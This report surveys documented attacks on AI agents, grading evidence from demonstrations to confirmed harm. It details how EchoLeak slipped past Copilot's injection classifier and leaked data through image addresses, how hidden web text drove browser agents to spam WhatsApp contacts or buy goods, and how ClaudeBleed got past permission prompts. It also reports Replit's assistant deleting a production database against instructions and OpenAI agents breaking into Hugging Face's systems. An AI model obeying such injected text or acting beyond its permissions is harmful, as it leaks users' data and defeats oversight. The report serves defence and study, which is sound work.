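# Attacks on and by AI Agents: What Had Been Documented by the End of 2026

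## What an AI agent is and how it can be attacked

An AI agent is a language model that is connected to tools, data and credentials and takes several steps towards a goal. While a chatbot answers a question and leaves any action to the person who asked, an agent can search a mailbox, change a file or run a program itself. It does this with access that somebody has given it, which makes it both useful and worth attacking.

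Researchers have shown since 2023 that outsiders can take control of such systems, and for about two years most of the evidence came from demonstrations. By 2026 vendors were publishing numbered vulnerabilities in agent products, attackers were exploiting some of them, and agents had themselves broken into real companies' systems. The share of the evidence that shows actual harm, rather than the possibility of harm, varies with the kind of attack. The kinds differ mainly in which part of the agent they exploit.

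### The parts of an office assistant

Suppose a company gives its staff an assistant that reads mail, searches files and sends messages. An employee asks it to find the contract a client has written about and send the client the signed copy.

The assistant is built around a large language model (LLM), like those behind ChatGPT and Claude. The model only takes in and produces text, so it cannot open a mailbox by itself. An ordinary program around it carries out the actions. This program first assembles the model's input: the developer's standing instructions, a list of available tools with their descriptions, and the employee's request. The model then outputs a line of text specifying a mail search. The program runs the search, adds the client's email to the earlier text, and passes it all back to the model. The model's next outputs specify a file search and then a message with an attachment,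 and the program carries out each in turn to complete the task. Researchers call this loop of reasoning, action and observation ReAct, and *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) treats it as the typical design.

The tools need credentials, the keys or tokens with which the program logs in to the mail system and the file store. Those systems check the token but not the reason for the request, so the agent can do whatever its token allows, whether or not the employee wanted it. Organisations often grant too much access. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, gives two examples: a calendar bot that can see everybody's meetings when it needs only those of the person asking, and an email assistant that can write to any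 inbox.

The assistant also has a memory, which consists of notes that the program keeps from one session and inserts into the next, so the employee doesn't have to explain again who the client is. In a company, the program may run on an agent server, which is software such as Langflow or LiteLLM that builds, runs or connects agents and often stores their keys. Outside suppliers can add tools and skills to the assistant. Through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to outside tools, the assistant can use, for example, a translation service that another firm offers on an MCP server. It can also load a skill, which is a package of instructions, sometimes with code, for a task such as filling in expense claims.

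### Instructions and data in one stream

The model receives the developer's rules, the employee's request and the client's email as a single sequence of tokens, the word fragments in which a language model handles text. Special markers show where each message begins and whose it is, but the markers are also tokens. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* points out that these markers are all that distinguishes a system instruction from the output of a tool; the architecture does not separate them. Training can teach a model to give text after one marker more weight than text after another, but nothing forces the model to do so.

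An attacker can use this without touching the company's systems. He sends the employee an email that includes, perhaps in white letters on a white background, an instruction to collect some confidential files and forward them. She never sees the instruction, but the assistant fetches the email while doing the job, and the instruction ends up in the same sequence as hers. If the model follows it, the program carries out the resulting tool calls with her credentials, since a tool call looks the same whatever prompted it. Text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions is called prompt injection. Security people call it indirect when the attacker hides the text in content that the model reads, as in this example.

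The term prompt injection dates from 2022. Indirect prompt injection followed in 2023, when Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues, in *Not what you've signed up for*, tested it on Microsoft's Bing Chat, code-completion engines and applications they had built for the purpose. Text hidden from the user on a web page could steer the Bing Chat sidebar once the model read the page. They also wrote, before there were many office assistants, that a program able to read mail, access personal data and send mail might be open to attack with no human involved, and that the injected text might copy itself from mailbox to mailbox like a worm.

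Engineers have largely solved this confusion of data with instructions in databases. In SQL injection, a nearly thirty-year-old attack on websites, the attacker types a database command into a form field meant for something like a surname. Parameterised queries prevent this by passing the surname to the database separately, so that the engine never interprets it as a command. In December 2025, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, warned in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* against expecting the same fix for language models, because they only predict the next token and have no separate categories for commands and data. He calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy". In security, a confused deputy is a program with high privileges that somebody with lower privileges tricks into misusing them. Engineers can normally fix such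 a program, but David C doubts that they can ever fully fix a language model. He tells designers to assume that a successful injection could do whatever an attacker with direct access to the agent's tools could do.

Operating systems offer a second precedent by marking a region of memory as either writable or executable, so that a processor won't run an attacker's data as a program. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) compares current defences against prompt injection with this mechanism and finds no widely adopted equivalent for language models.

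Some versions of the claim that no complete cure exists are stronger than others. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) offers a proof that perfect prevention is mathematically impossible. The proof covers models that map instructions and data into the same vector space with no enforced separation between them, so it does not rule out perfect prevention in a future design that enforces one. Even a defence that failed only once in a million attempts would not count as perfect.

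The experimental evidence is less sweeping but more useful to anyone deploying an agent. *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* (2024) tested nine models of the time and found that none had a dedicated mechanism for separating the two. Better prompts and extra training didn't produce a model that separated them reliably and was still of much use. Those models are old now, but *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a review of later defences, reaches a milder version of the same conclusion. It finds that training a model to rank instructions by their source lowers the risk without removing it, as does marking untrusted text. The studies behind this finding differ in their agents, attacks and definitions of success, so their results can't be combined into one figure for how much safer a defended agent is.

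*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), by researchers from Google, Nvidia and several universities, argues that builders should treat the model as an untrusted component. It accepts that defences inside the model are worth having because they lower the risk, but objects to relying on them alone. A model's behaviour can vary from one run to the next and a patient attacker can keep trying, so the researchers want separate software to check every action against an explicit policy before it happens. They conjecture that persistent attackers will always get past defences inside the model, and can point to many that failed once attackers adapted.

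Forbidding the assistant to act on anything it finds in an email would block requests the employee wants it to carry out, such as the client's request for the signed copy. Similarly, an agent using an unfamiliar web service has to follow the service's documentation. A workable rule therefore has to separate welcome instructions from unwelcome ones, sometimes within the same message, and *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* lists this among the open research problems. Even a clean separation would not prevent every attack, because a forged invoice with the wrong account number contains no instruction, and the number can still end up in a payment.

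*Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) distinguishes the presence of an injection from the success of an attack. The model may summarise the poisoned email and ignore the order in it. It may also follow the order and try to call the forwarding tool, but the surrounding program may block the call. A count of emails that contain hidden instructions therefore measures attempted attacks, and the number that succeed can be far lower.

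### Where the assistant can fail

Hidden instructions can arrive by email, but also in a shared document, a calendar invitation, or a web page that a search turns up. Memory makes the problem worse, because an instruction that the program saves as a note returns in later sessions. Through a flaw in ChatGPT's macOS app, one poisoned document or web page could plant a memory that made the app send all the user's later conversations to an attacker's server. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* includes this flaw among eleven attacks on real products, and classifies all eleven as letting information flow somewhere it should not have. The office assistant is especially exposed because it has private data, takes in untrusted content and can communicate with the outside. The researcher Simon Willison calls this combination the "lethal trifecta", as Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives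 most agentic AI security failures in production* recounts. Removing any one of the three stops a hidden instruction from sending the files out by that route, but an assistant that cannot read outside mail, or cannot send any, is much less useful.

The tools and skills an assistant loads can also be malicious. A tool returns text to the model, so a malicious one can inject instructions just as an email can, and a skill is itself a set of instructions. If either comes with code, the code may run without the attacker having to trick the model. Models also choose tools with persuasive descriptions more often, according to the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners. They describe a hypothetical procurement agent with wide access to finance systems and contracts. An attacker who compromises one minor tool in its workflow gains the agent's power to alter contracts and approve payments,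 and the audit logs look normal because every step happened under the agent's own identity.

An attacker can break into the server an agent runs on through an ordinary software flaw, without using hidden instructions. The flaw might, for example, permit remote code execution, which means running commands on someone else's machine over a network. The attacker can then steal the agent's stored keys and use them to log in to the mail and file systems as the agent. A stolen key gives wider access if the company uses it for several agents, and works for longer if the company never changes its keys. The agencies want organisations to handle AI security within their existing cyber security, which is hard to argue against for this part of an agent.

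Sometimes the attacker is the person giving the agent instructions. The agencies describe an agent that installs software updates and has write access to the whole file system. An insider asks it to apply a patch and also to clean up the firewall logs, and it does both. Other attackers set up their own agent, with the same parts as the office assistant but with hacking tools instead of a mailbox. These attacks don't require a flaw in the agent, because it is doing what its operator intends.

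An agent can also do damage without an attacker. In 2025 a coding assistant from Replit, a company whose service builds software on request, deleted a production database despite explicit instructions to change nothing. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents, running in internal evaluations with some safeguards off, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without direction from an outside attacker. According to Help Net Security, OWASP, an open community that publishes free guidance on software security, argues for treating such failures as a security matter because the permissions that allow an agent to cause damage by mistake are the ones an attacker would use through prompt injection. Restricting permissions therefore limits both kinds of damage, but a filter that looks for hidden instructions does not help when the agent goes wrong without them.

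### From plausible threats to recorded ones

OWASP's *State of Agentic AI Security and Governance 1.0* (August 2025) catalogued plausible threats, according to Help Net Security. OWASP's *State of Agentic AI Security and Governance 2.01* (June 2026) lists CVEs (public identifiers for individual software vulnerabilities), vendors' advisories or reports of breaches for nearly every category of risk.

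The OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications was published between the two, in December 2025. It lists ten kinds of risk, from the hijacking of an agent's goals to agents that go rogue. OWASP (2025) credits more than 100 contributors and presents the list as a companion to its older Top 10 for applications built on language models, which ranks prompt injection first. OWASP maps prompt injection to six of the ten agent risks, so one incident can easily belong under several headings.

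The turn towards incidents had already begun with that list. Its announcement, *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025), named an example for six of the ten entries and declared that "These are not theoretical risks." One example, the Replit deletion, destroyed data that was in use. Another was a demonstration in which the security firm Positive Security showed that a web page could get Auto-GPT, an early agent program, to run an attacker's commands on its host machine. *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026), a set of slides from January, illustrated the other four entries with general scenarios, such as a false alarm that spreads through a chain of defensive agents until they shut down a healthy network.

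Compared with that, having records for nearly every category six months later is a real change, but it has more than one possible cause. More agents in use, and more researchers examining them, would lengthen a list of CVEs even if no criminal had attacked any of the products. A CVE shows only that a flaw exists, and it takes a breach report to show that there was a victim. The word "incident" can refer to either. OWASP describes the 2026 edition of its language-model list as grounded in thousands of real-world incidents, but the December 2025 announcement had used the same word for both Positive Security's demonstration and Replit's lost database.

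## What a demonstration, a CVE and an incident report each prove

People use "incident" so loosely that a count of incidents doesn't measure how much damage agents have caused. It helps more to sort the evidence by what somebody observed. Five grades cover most of what people have published about agents: a laboratory demonstration, a demonstration against a shipped product, a flaw that the vendor has acknowledged, an observed attempt, and confirmed harm. Each grade applies to a single claim, because one story can contain several claims. For example, a company may confirm that an intruder got in while nobody knows whether the intruder took anything.

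### The five grades

In a laboratory demonstration, researchers attack an agent they set up themselves, usually with invented data. This shows that the attack can work under the conditions they chose, but not whether any agent in daily use has the same permissions and lacks the same safeguards.

A demonstration against a shipped product removes some of that doubt. The Bing Chat test by Greshake and colleagues is an example, because the product had real users. But researchers normally attack a product through their own accounts and with settings they chose, and the vendor may change the product a week later. One success doesn't show how often the attack works or whether a criminal has tried it.

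When a vendor publishes an advisory or assigns a CVE, somebody who can read the source code has agreed that the flaw is real, and customers usually learn which versions have it. This does not establish whether anyone has exploited the flaw.

An observed attempt is an attack by a real adversary that somebody saw, whether or not it worked. It shows that an attacker thought the method was worth trying, which demonstrations can't show, but it doesn't show that the attacker gained anything.

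Confirmed harm is a documented consequence for a real person or organisation, such as stolen records or a deleted database. One case is not enough to estimate how often such harm occurs, and the agent's part in it can be hard to establish, since a criminal who used an agent to steal records might have been able to steal them without one. Harm can also occur without an attacker, as in the Replit deletion.

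A claim's grade does not depend on whether anyone independent has checked it. A university's laboratory attack supports only a modest claim, but the evidence is good if three other groups have repeated the attack. When a company says that criminals have robbed its customers and gives no supporting details, the claim is serious and the evidence is poor.

### What research demonstrations assume

How much a demonstration proves depends on what the researchers let the attacker know and do. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 66 studies of agent security and looked closely at 22 that had carried out attacks and released some of their material, such as code or attack prompts.

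In 13 of the 22 studies, the attacker is "black-box", meaning he can send the system input but knows nothing about the model's internals. Three studies give him partial knowledge, one covers both cases, and five are "white-box", with full access to the model. An outsider attacking a commercial assistant seldom has that access, although anyone can download and study an open-weight model. Only seven of the 22 studies tested a defence, and none of those was white-box.

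The label "black-box" describes only what the attacker knows, so a black-box attack isn't necessarily realistic. In one of the black-box studies, the attacker intercepts and rewrites the messages that cooperating agents send each other, which in most companies would require breaking into something first. Readers therefore need to know the attacker's starting position as well as his knowledge. Baek and colleagues want tests to specify both, along with the attacker's budget.

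The studies also measure different things. Papers commonly report an "attack success rate", but success may mean that the model wrote forbidden text, chose a malicious tool, disclosed information or changed something in an outside system. AgentDojo, a test environment with simulated email, banking and travel tasks, checks whether the attacker achieved his goal in that environment. In one experiment on intercepted messages, an attack succeeded if it changed the agents' answers to a multiple-choice test in the way the attacker wanted. The review proposes separating three outcomes: a change in the model's response, a change in the agent's plan or action, and a verified change in the state of a system. An attack could have a 90% success rate by the first measure and a rate near zero by the last.

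The review provides limited evidence about reproducibility. It included only studies with public material, so its 22 studies can't show how common such releases are. Its table lists 20 that released code but only eight that released evaluation scripts or configurations. Baek and colleagues didn't rerun the experiments, and they warn that available material may be incomplete or may not run. Even complete material may give a different result later, because companies change their proprietary models and an agent can take a different path on each run. Repeating an agent experiment properly requires the model and tool versions, the permissions, the agent's starting memory, and a record of each step.

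Sixteen of the 22 studies tested a single agent, and few followed an attack from one session into the next. They therefore offer much better evidence about a poisoned web page than about a compromise that lasts for months. These counts describe only the 22 studies, not the whole field.

### Who assigns a CVE

The CVE Program, which the US cybersecurity agency CISA sponsors, leaves the assignment of CVE numbers to numbering authorities. These authorities include software suppliers, open-source projects, researchers and national response teams. The *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), in force since 25 August, give the authority with the most appropriate scope the first decision on whether a product has a vulnerability. If the product's supplier is an authority, it usually makes that decision.

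A flaw can get a CVE number without the vendor's agreement. If the flaw is already public and the vendor refuses a number or doesn't answer within 72 hours, a supervising body must decide for itself whether there is a vulnerability. If it finds one, it must get another authority to assign the number. The non-profit MITRE acts as an assigner of last resort, and it assesses "to the extent practical" whether there is reasonable evidence that the flaw exists. A CVE that the vendor hasn't agreed to may carry a "disputed" tag. It doesn't belong in the grade of acknowledged flaws, because as evidence it is closer to a demonstration.

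The rules for assigning a CVE number require reasonable evidence of a vulnerability that is, or will become, public, but they don't require a victim, an attacker or a fix. The year in the number doesn't reliably show when events happened, because it can be the year of disclosure, publication or reservation of the number.

Flaws in hosted services often get no CVE, even though the CVE Program forbids the authorities that assign CVEs to refuse one solely because a product runs in the cloud or uses AI. The program also has a special tag for products that exist only as hosted services. But an authority must not assign a CVE to a flaw that nobody intends to disclose, and a provider that finds a flaw in its own assistant can fix it on its own servers without telling anyone. The program urges disclosure if the flaw could cause significant harm or if people outside the company need to act or assess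 their risk, but a provider can easily conclude that neither condition applies. Other providers do disclose such flaws. Microsoft, for example, assigned a CVE to EchoLeak, a data-leak flaw in its hosted Copilot assistant, although customers had nothing to install.

Several other weaknesses of agents fall outside the system:

- An authority should not normally treat a way around an "inherently imperfect" detection technique as a vulnerability. A filter that looks for hidden instructions seems to be such a technique, so a new phrasing that slips past it would usually get no number.
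- General-purpose malicious code is never a vulnerability. A skill that somebody wrote to steal passwords therefore gets no CVE, whereas a legitimate tool that an attacker has tampered with may get one.
- A product that was never publicly available should get none, which leaves out the agents that companies build for their own staff.

CVE counts are also less informative than they look. Ten products that share the same vulnerable code share one CVE, but if each implements a specification badly when a secure way of using it exists, each gets its own. A fault in how developers use MCP could lead to one CVE or dozens, depending on where the authorities decide it lies.

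### Severity scores and the KEV catalogue

A CVE record often comes with a CVSS score. The usual base score is calculated from fixed questions about whether an attacker can reach the flaw over a network, what privileges the attack requires, whether a user has to do something, and how badly the data or the service would suffer. It doesn't account for how many attackers are interested or how many organisations run the product, though news reports tend to quote it as a measure of danger. Criminals may ignore a flaw that scores 9.8 and make daily use of one that scores 6. The organisation that assigns the CVE can also add the score, according to the CVE programme's podcast, We Speak CVE, so a vendor may be scoring a flaw in its own product.

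The score also can't reflect where a customer has deployed the product. In CISA's example, the same flaw is far more urgent on an internet-facing server with privileged access to customer accounts than on an internal server that hosts the cafeteria menu.

CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue comes closer to recording real attacks. CISA's *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities* sets three conditions for an entry: the flaw has a CVE, there is reliable evidence that someone has exploited it in the wild, and there is a clear remedy. Exploitability, meaning how easy an attack would be, is not a criterion. Scanning for vulnerable machines, security research and published proofs of concept don't count as exploitation.

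Failed attacks can qualify a flaw for CISA's catalogue. CISA counts attempts against systems that turned out not to be vulnerable, as well as attacks on honeypots, the decoy systems that defenders set up to record intruders. By CISA's own definition, an entry guarantees only that someone observed an attempt, although the agency describes the catalogue as covering flaws "causing immediate harm".

The conditions exclude weaknesses that no patch can remove, such as prompt injection in general, which has no CVE because it isn't a flaw in one product. Besides patches, CISA accepts the removal of a product that can't be updated, and SecurityWeek adds workarounds and mitigations. An agency could therefore be ordered to switch off a particular assistant, but it can't remove the weakness from every assistant without giving up assistants.

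CISA defines exploitation as someone running malicious code on a system without the owner's permission. That definition fits a break-in at an agent server, and CISA's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities includes a flaw in Langflow. It fits poorly when a sentence in an email gets an assistant to forward a file, because the only code that runs is the assistant's own. A product's absence from the catalogue is therefore weak evidence that nobody has attacked it through prompt injection.

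CISA no longer treats a KEV entry as sufficient for ranking a flaw. Its older directive, *BOD 22-01*, required federal civilian agencies to fix listed flaws by set deadlines. In June 2026, CISA issued BOD 26-04 (CISA, 2026), which tells them to fix high-risk flaws quickly and defer the rest. According to Digital Watch's *CISA updates vulnerability remediation rules*, agencies must now consider four factors, which do not include the CVSS score: whether the affected system is exposed, whether the flaw is in the catalogue, whether attackers can automate the attack, and what a successful attack would do.

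### Who is reporting, and why

Honeypots are good evidence of attempts, because a decoy has no legitimate visitors and its operator can record everything an intruder does. They work best for attacks that scan the internet for any vulnerable server. Someone who sends a document with hidden instructions to one company's finance department will not touch a honeypot, so honeypot data is likely to overstate the share of server attacks relative to attacks that use hidden instructions. The number of hits is also a poor measure of the number of attackers, since one person with a script can produce thousands. Many operators sell what they collect, and SC Media quotes CISA, one of the buyers, on subscriptions to threat intelligence that include honeypot detections.

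Security vendors' telemetry, the records their software sends back from customers' machines, covers real organisations instead of decoys, but only the vendor's customers and only what the software recognises. The security company ESET reported that detections of Lumma Stealer, a program that steals passwords, fell by 86% in the second half of 2025. The fall followed an international operation against the program, so a real decline is plausible, but a new version that the software missed would also lower the figure. Outsiders can rarely inspect the underlying records. Vendors also earn money when customers worry about new threats, so their descriptions of how serious a threat is need closer checking than their file samples.

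When an AI developer reports an incident that involves its own model, it may be the only party with the conversations and tool calls. CyberScoop's *NYU team behind AI-powered malware dubbed ‘PromptLock’* recounts Anthropic's August 2025 report that a criminal had used Claude against at least 17 organisations. Nobody outside the company could have worked that out from one victim's systems. A developer has reason to play down an embarrassing incident, but a story about a powerful model and a watchful security team is also good publicity. I expect such accounts to be more reliable on whether something happened than on why it happened or how much the model did unaided.

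Anonymous claims are the weakest of these sources, although they sometimes prove true. Ransomware gangs name supposed victims on leak sites to frighten them into paying, and the gangs benefit from appearing active. Even so, researchers use these sites for respectable statistics, including the rise in ransomware victims that ESET reported for 2025. Such a claim should not be graded until a victim confirms it or somebody examines the stolen data. Compilations such as the Agent Incident Registry inherit their sources' weaknesses.

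### PromptLock

In August 2025 ESET announced that it had found the first known AI-powered ransomware, which it named PromptLock (ESET, 2025). It found the files on VirusTotal, where anyone can upload a suspicious file for antivirus programs to scan. Ransomware normally carries finished code for encrypting a victim's files, but PromptLock carried prompts for an open-weight OpenAI model, which wrote the code while the program ran.

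ESET had the files but had not identified a victim. It published digital fingerprints of seven samples so that other companies could find and examine them. It knew nothing about their origin except that a user in the United States had uploaded them. The prompts contained a Bitcoin address reportedly linked to Bitcoin's inventor, Satoshi Nakamoto, which somebody hoping to collect a ransom would hardly have chosen.

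ESET said from the start that it had not seen PromptLock in actual attacks, and that the program was probably a proof of concept or unfinished work. But its press release on 27 August called the discovery "a potential turning point in how cybercriminals operate" and the threat "very real". Readers who saw only the headline could easily have believed that criminals were using it.

The program came from New York University. Md Raz, a doctoral student there, told CyberScoop that his team had uploaded its prototype to VirusTotal during final testing, and that ESET had found it without knowing where it came from. According to iTnews' *Academic researchers created AI-powered "PromptLock" ransomware*, the team hadn't clearly marked the upload as academic. NYU Tandon, the university's engineering school, states in *AI-Powered Ransomware That Sparked Concern Was NYU's Work* that ESET learned two days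 after its announcement that this was "not actual malware" but a research prototype. ESET dated its correction 3 September, a week after the press release, and was more cautious about the match, writing that the university's prototype "closely resembles" the samples.

Raz, Udeshi and colleagues (2025) built the prototype in *Ransomware 3.0* to find out whether a language model could run the stages of a ransomware attack without a human operator. Their tests begin on a machine that the attacker has already infected and that can reach a language model. The researchers didn't model how the infection would happen, how the program might spread through a network or evade security software, or whether anybody would pay. Their laboratory demonstration therefore covers only the middle of an attack and can't show that a whole attack would succeed against a defended company.

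Outside companies have checked PromptLock fairly well. ESET analysed the files before it knew who had made them, and Splunk's *PromptLock PoC Ransomware* gives a second company's analysis. Both confirm that the samples use a language model to generate malicious scripts. Neither company repeated the university's experiments, so the evidence for the reported performance still comes from the researchers' own paper.

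After the correction, ESET maintained that its findings "remain valid" and that the samples were the first known case of AI-powered ransomware. ESET and the university don't disagree about any fact. ESET's description is defensible if ransomware means any program that behaves like ransomware, and so is the university's "not actual malware" if malware implies a criminal. I find ESET's later wording harder to defend. Its December 2025 threat report opened with the claim that AI-powered malware had "moved from theory to reality" with the discovery of PromptLock. ESET's online summary doesn't mention the university, and although it refers to a handful of other AI-driven threats, it presents PromptLock as the turning point.

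OODA Loop's *AI malware emerges as major cybersecurity threat*, a short brief on the same threat report, went further, describing AI-powered malware as "now targeting systems globally" with PromptLock as the leading example. iTnews wrote that ESET had judged the files to be the work of malicious actors, which ESET's own post contradicts. Articles like these add no evidence to the first announcement, however many there are, because their writers had not examined anything new. The researchers benefited from the confusion. Raz told CyberScoop that presenting the program as "in the wild" had made the coverage widespread, and he called the upload a stroke of luck.

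In *NYU Researchers Develop AI-Powered Ransomware Prototype* (2025), the OECD's incident monitor classifies the prototype as a hazard rather than an incident, because it could plausibly lead to harm but had not caused any.

### Questions to put to any report

- What did somebody actually observe: a test, a flaw, an attempt or a loss?
- Whose system was it, and what access did the attacker have at the start?
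- If the report gives a success rate, what counted as success?
- If there is a CVE, who assigned it, and does the vendor accept it?
- If there is no CVE or KEV entry, could this kind of weakness have received one?
- Has a victim confirmed the loss, or has anyone outside the reporting organisation examined the files or logs?
- What does the reporting organisation sell, and has it corrected its account since?

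## Hidden instructions that make assistants and browsers leak data

The best-documented attack on an office assistant is EchoLeak, which could steal data from Microsoft 365 Copilot with one email. Copilot answers employees' questions using their mail, files and chats. Aim Labs, Aim Security's research group, built a working attack and reported it to Microsoft in January 2025. The group's own account, *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025), traces the data from the mailbox to the attacker's server.

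### EchoLeak step by step

The attacker had no access to Copilot and needed only the email address of an employee who did. Microsoft screened incoming text with a classifier that looked for prompt injection. Aim Labs got past it with an email that phrased the instructions as a request to the employee and never mentioned Copilot or AI. Filters struggle to catch such messages because requests to gather documents are common in office email. Ravia adds that there are few good collections of real injections for training a classifier.

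The email stayed in the mailbox until the employee asked Copilot a question related to it. Before the model answers, Copilot searches the company's data for related passages and adds them to the model's input, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. Such searches commonly represent passages as points in a space where texts with similar meanings are close together, then pick the points nearest the question. A short email on one subject would be retrieved only for questions near that subject, so Aim Labs wrote a long one with sections on topics such as onboarding, personnel questions and leave, and repeated its instructions in each. Search systems split long texts into chunks, so each section could match a question separately. Aim Labs didn't know which search method Copilot used, but Copilot retrieved the email for questions on various topics, though Ravia doesn't say how often.

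At that point the model's input contained the employee's question, internal documents and the attacker's email in one sequence. In the email, the attacker told the model to find the most sensitive information in that input and put it in a web address. Aim Labs calls this an "LLM scope violation", meaning that text from outside the organisation directs the model to data from inside it. The attacker could get only what was already in that conversation: the chat history, whatever Copilot had fetched for the question, and details such as the user's name.

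The browser then sent the data out. To display an image, a browser requests it from the server named in the image's address, and the request includes the rest of the address. Copilot's answer contained an image with the secret in its address, so the browser sent the secret as soon as the answer appeared. Microsoft had two safeguards against this. Copilot deleted outside links from its answers, but it missed links written in a less common way. The page also loaded images only from approved domains, but one of these belonged to a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch outside addresses, and Aim Labs sent the image request through it. The employee would have noticed a broken image at most, and the attacker had also told the model not to cite the email as a source.

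"Zero-click" means the employee didn't have to open the email or follow a link. The attack still required her to ask Copilot about something close enough to one of the email's many topics.

Two of the defences that failed, the link filter and the list of approved domains, are conventional web security, and Microsoft could fix them like any other bug. Keeping outside email out of the input that contains internal documents makes Copilot less useful, because employees want answers that draw on both. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) mentions reports that Microsoft added options to exclude external email from Copilot's answers in some contexts, and notes that Copilot then loses some relevant information.

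### A "real-world" exploit without a known victim

Microsoft deployed its fix on its own servers in May 2025 and published CVE-2025-32711 on 11 June. In the advisory, reproduced in exploitDog's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), Microsoft entered "No" for exploitation. The CVE record, copied in Genevois Informatique's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), gives a CVSS score of 9.3 out of 10 and lists exploitation as "none".

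Ravia writes that Microsoft confirmed that no customers were affected, and Windows Central's *Microsoft Copilot's own default configuration exposed users* reports the company's statement that attackers did not reach sensitive user data. Microsoft was in a good position to check, since it runs both Copilot and the Teams service through which the data would have travelled, but outsiders can't repeat the check. Aim Labs, which had no commercial reason to play the flaw down, also said it knew of no affected customers.

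Reddy and Gujral nevertheless call EchoLeak the first "real-world" exploit of its kind in their paper's full title. The phrase is accurate if it describes the target, because Aim Labs attacked the service that companies were using, with Microsoft's defences switched on. More than 10,000 businesses had adopted Copilot by mid-2024. But the paper also makes EchoLeak sound like a breach by describing it as the first known injection "weaponized to cause concrete data exfiltration" and contrasting it with earlier attacks that had caused no confirmed breaches. A few paragraphs later, Reddy and Gujral write that the coordinated disclosure prevented harm. The only data known to have left Copilot this way did so in the researchers' tests, so EchoLeak is an acknowledged flaw that was demonstrated unusually thoroughly.

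Whether EchoLeak was the first zero-click AI vulnerability also depends on the definition. Willison, in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, calls it an extended variant of an attack that researchers had already shown in a dozen products, in which the model puts private data into a link. According to Ravia, the earlier attacks either required the user to point the assistant at a malicious document or tightly limited what could leak.

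Since fixing EchoLeak, Microsoft has published *CVE-2026-42824* and *CVE-2026-26129 M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability*, and it fixed both flaws on its own servers too. The first has nearly the same description as EchoLeak, an injected command that lets an outsider obtain information over a network.

### Browser agents

An assistant like Copilot works with the data of the company using it, but a browser agent works with every site where its user is logged in, which may include her bank, her private mail and her employer's systems. Browsers have long relied on the same-origin policy, a rule that stops code on one website from reading data from another. The rule doesn't help when the agent reads a hostile page in one tab and then acts in another, because the browser treats the agent's actions as the logged-in user's own.

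At the Black Hat conference in August 2026, the security company Zenity demonstrated an attack on OpenAI's Atlas browser. According to Gulf News' *WhatsApp warning*, the researchers asked the browser to sign up for a newsletter through a link on X. Hidden text on the newsletter's page directed the agent to the user's open WhatsApp session, where it sent every contact an invitation to sign up for the same newsletter. A contact who passed the request to a similar agent would have spread the message further. The attack resembles the worm that Greshake and colleagues warned of in 2023.

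Atlas had filters, and some of its safeguards worked. It put a tablet in the user's Amazon basket but stopped before paying. The researchers then had Atlas ask Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant, to complete the purchase, and Rufus did so without any injected text. OpenAI's check covered its own agent's actions but not those of another company's agent.

Zenity's most drastic result involved Perplexity's browser, Comet. Because Comet could read and write files on the PC, a malicious calendar invitation took over the whole machine in about five seconds, according to SC Media's *Agentic anarchy*. Perplexity has fixed the flaw. Of the five companies whose products Zenity tested, only Google patched everything the researchers reported. The others said they couldn't reproduce some of the flaws, already knew of them or didn't think them worth fixing. OpenAI had strengthened Atlas earlier in the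 year and was retiring it by the time of the conference.

Reports of the same talk disagree about which product did best. SC Media names Chrome with Gemini, which the researchers couldn't get to tamper with local files, while Gulf News reports that Atlas had the strongest protections. Both may be true of different tests. The talk doesn't give a success rate for any product, so it can't settle the ranking, but it does show that the attacks worked at least once on products with real users. *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that LayerX, another security company, had similarly gotten AI browsers, including Atlas and Comet, to leak credentials in June.

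Some attacks on browser agents skip the hidden text and impersonate the user. In May 2026 LayerX disclosed ClaudeBleed, a flaw in Anthropic's Claude extension for Chrome. The extension trusted any script running on Claude's website, even if another browser extension had put it there. LayerX built such an extension, which asked for no permissions of its own, and used it to make Claude share a Google Drive file with an outsider and then delete the traces. Anthropic's patch added permission prompts for sensitive actions. LayerX got around it within three hours by forcing Claude into a mode called "Act without asking", according to aicentral, in *Open Sesame!*

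In July a different company, Manifold Security, found that the same product waited for the user's click before running any of nine built-in tasks but didn't check that a person had clicked. Another extension could forge the click and have Claude read the user's mail, documents and calendar. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Manifold rated the flaw as high severity, and as critical once the user has turned on "Act without asking". ClaudeBleed counts as an acknowledged flaw because Anthropic patched it, while Manifold's work counts as a demonstration against a shipped product. Both attacks require the victim to have installed a hostile extension, and getting one installed is much harder for an attacker than sending an email or a calendar invitation.

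aicentral concludes from the quick bypass that permission prompts can't restore the isolation that a browser agent removes by design. That goes a little further than the evidence. A prompt is weak if the attacker can switch it off, but the purchase that Atlas refused to complete shows that a check on a specific action can hold. Vendors' judgement of severity is a separate problem. In October 2025 LayerX reported CometJacking, in which a prompt inside a link made Comet send out data from connected services, and Perplexity at first classified the report as having no security impact.

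### Poisoned memory

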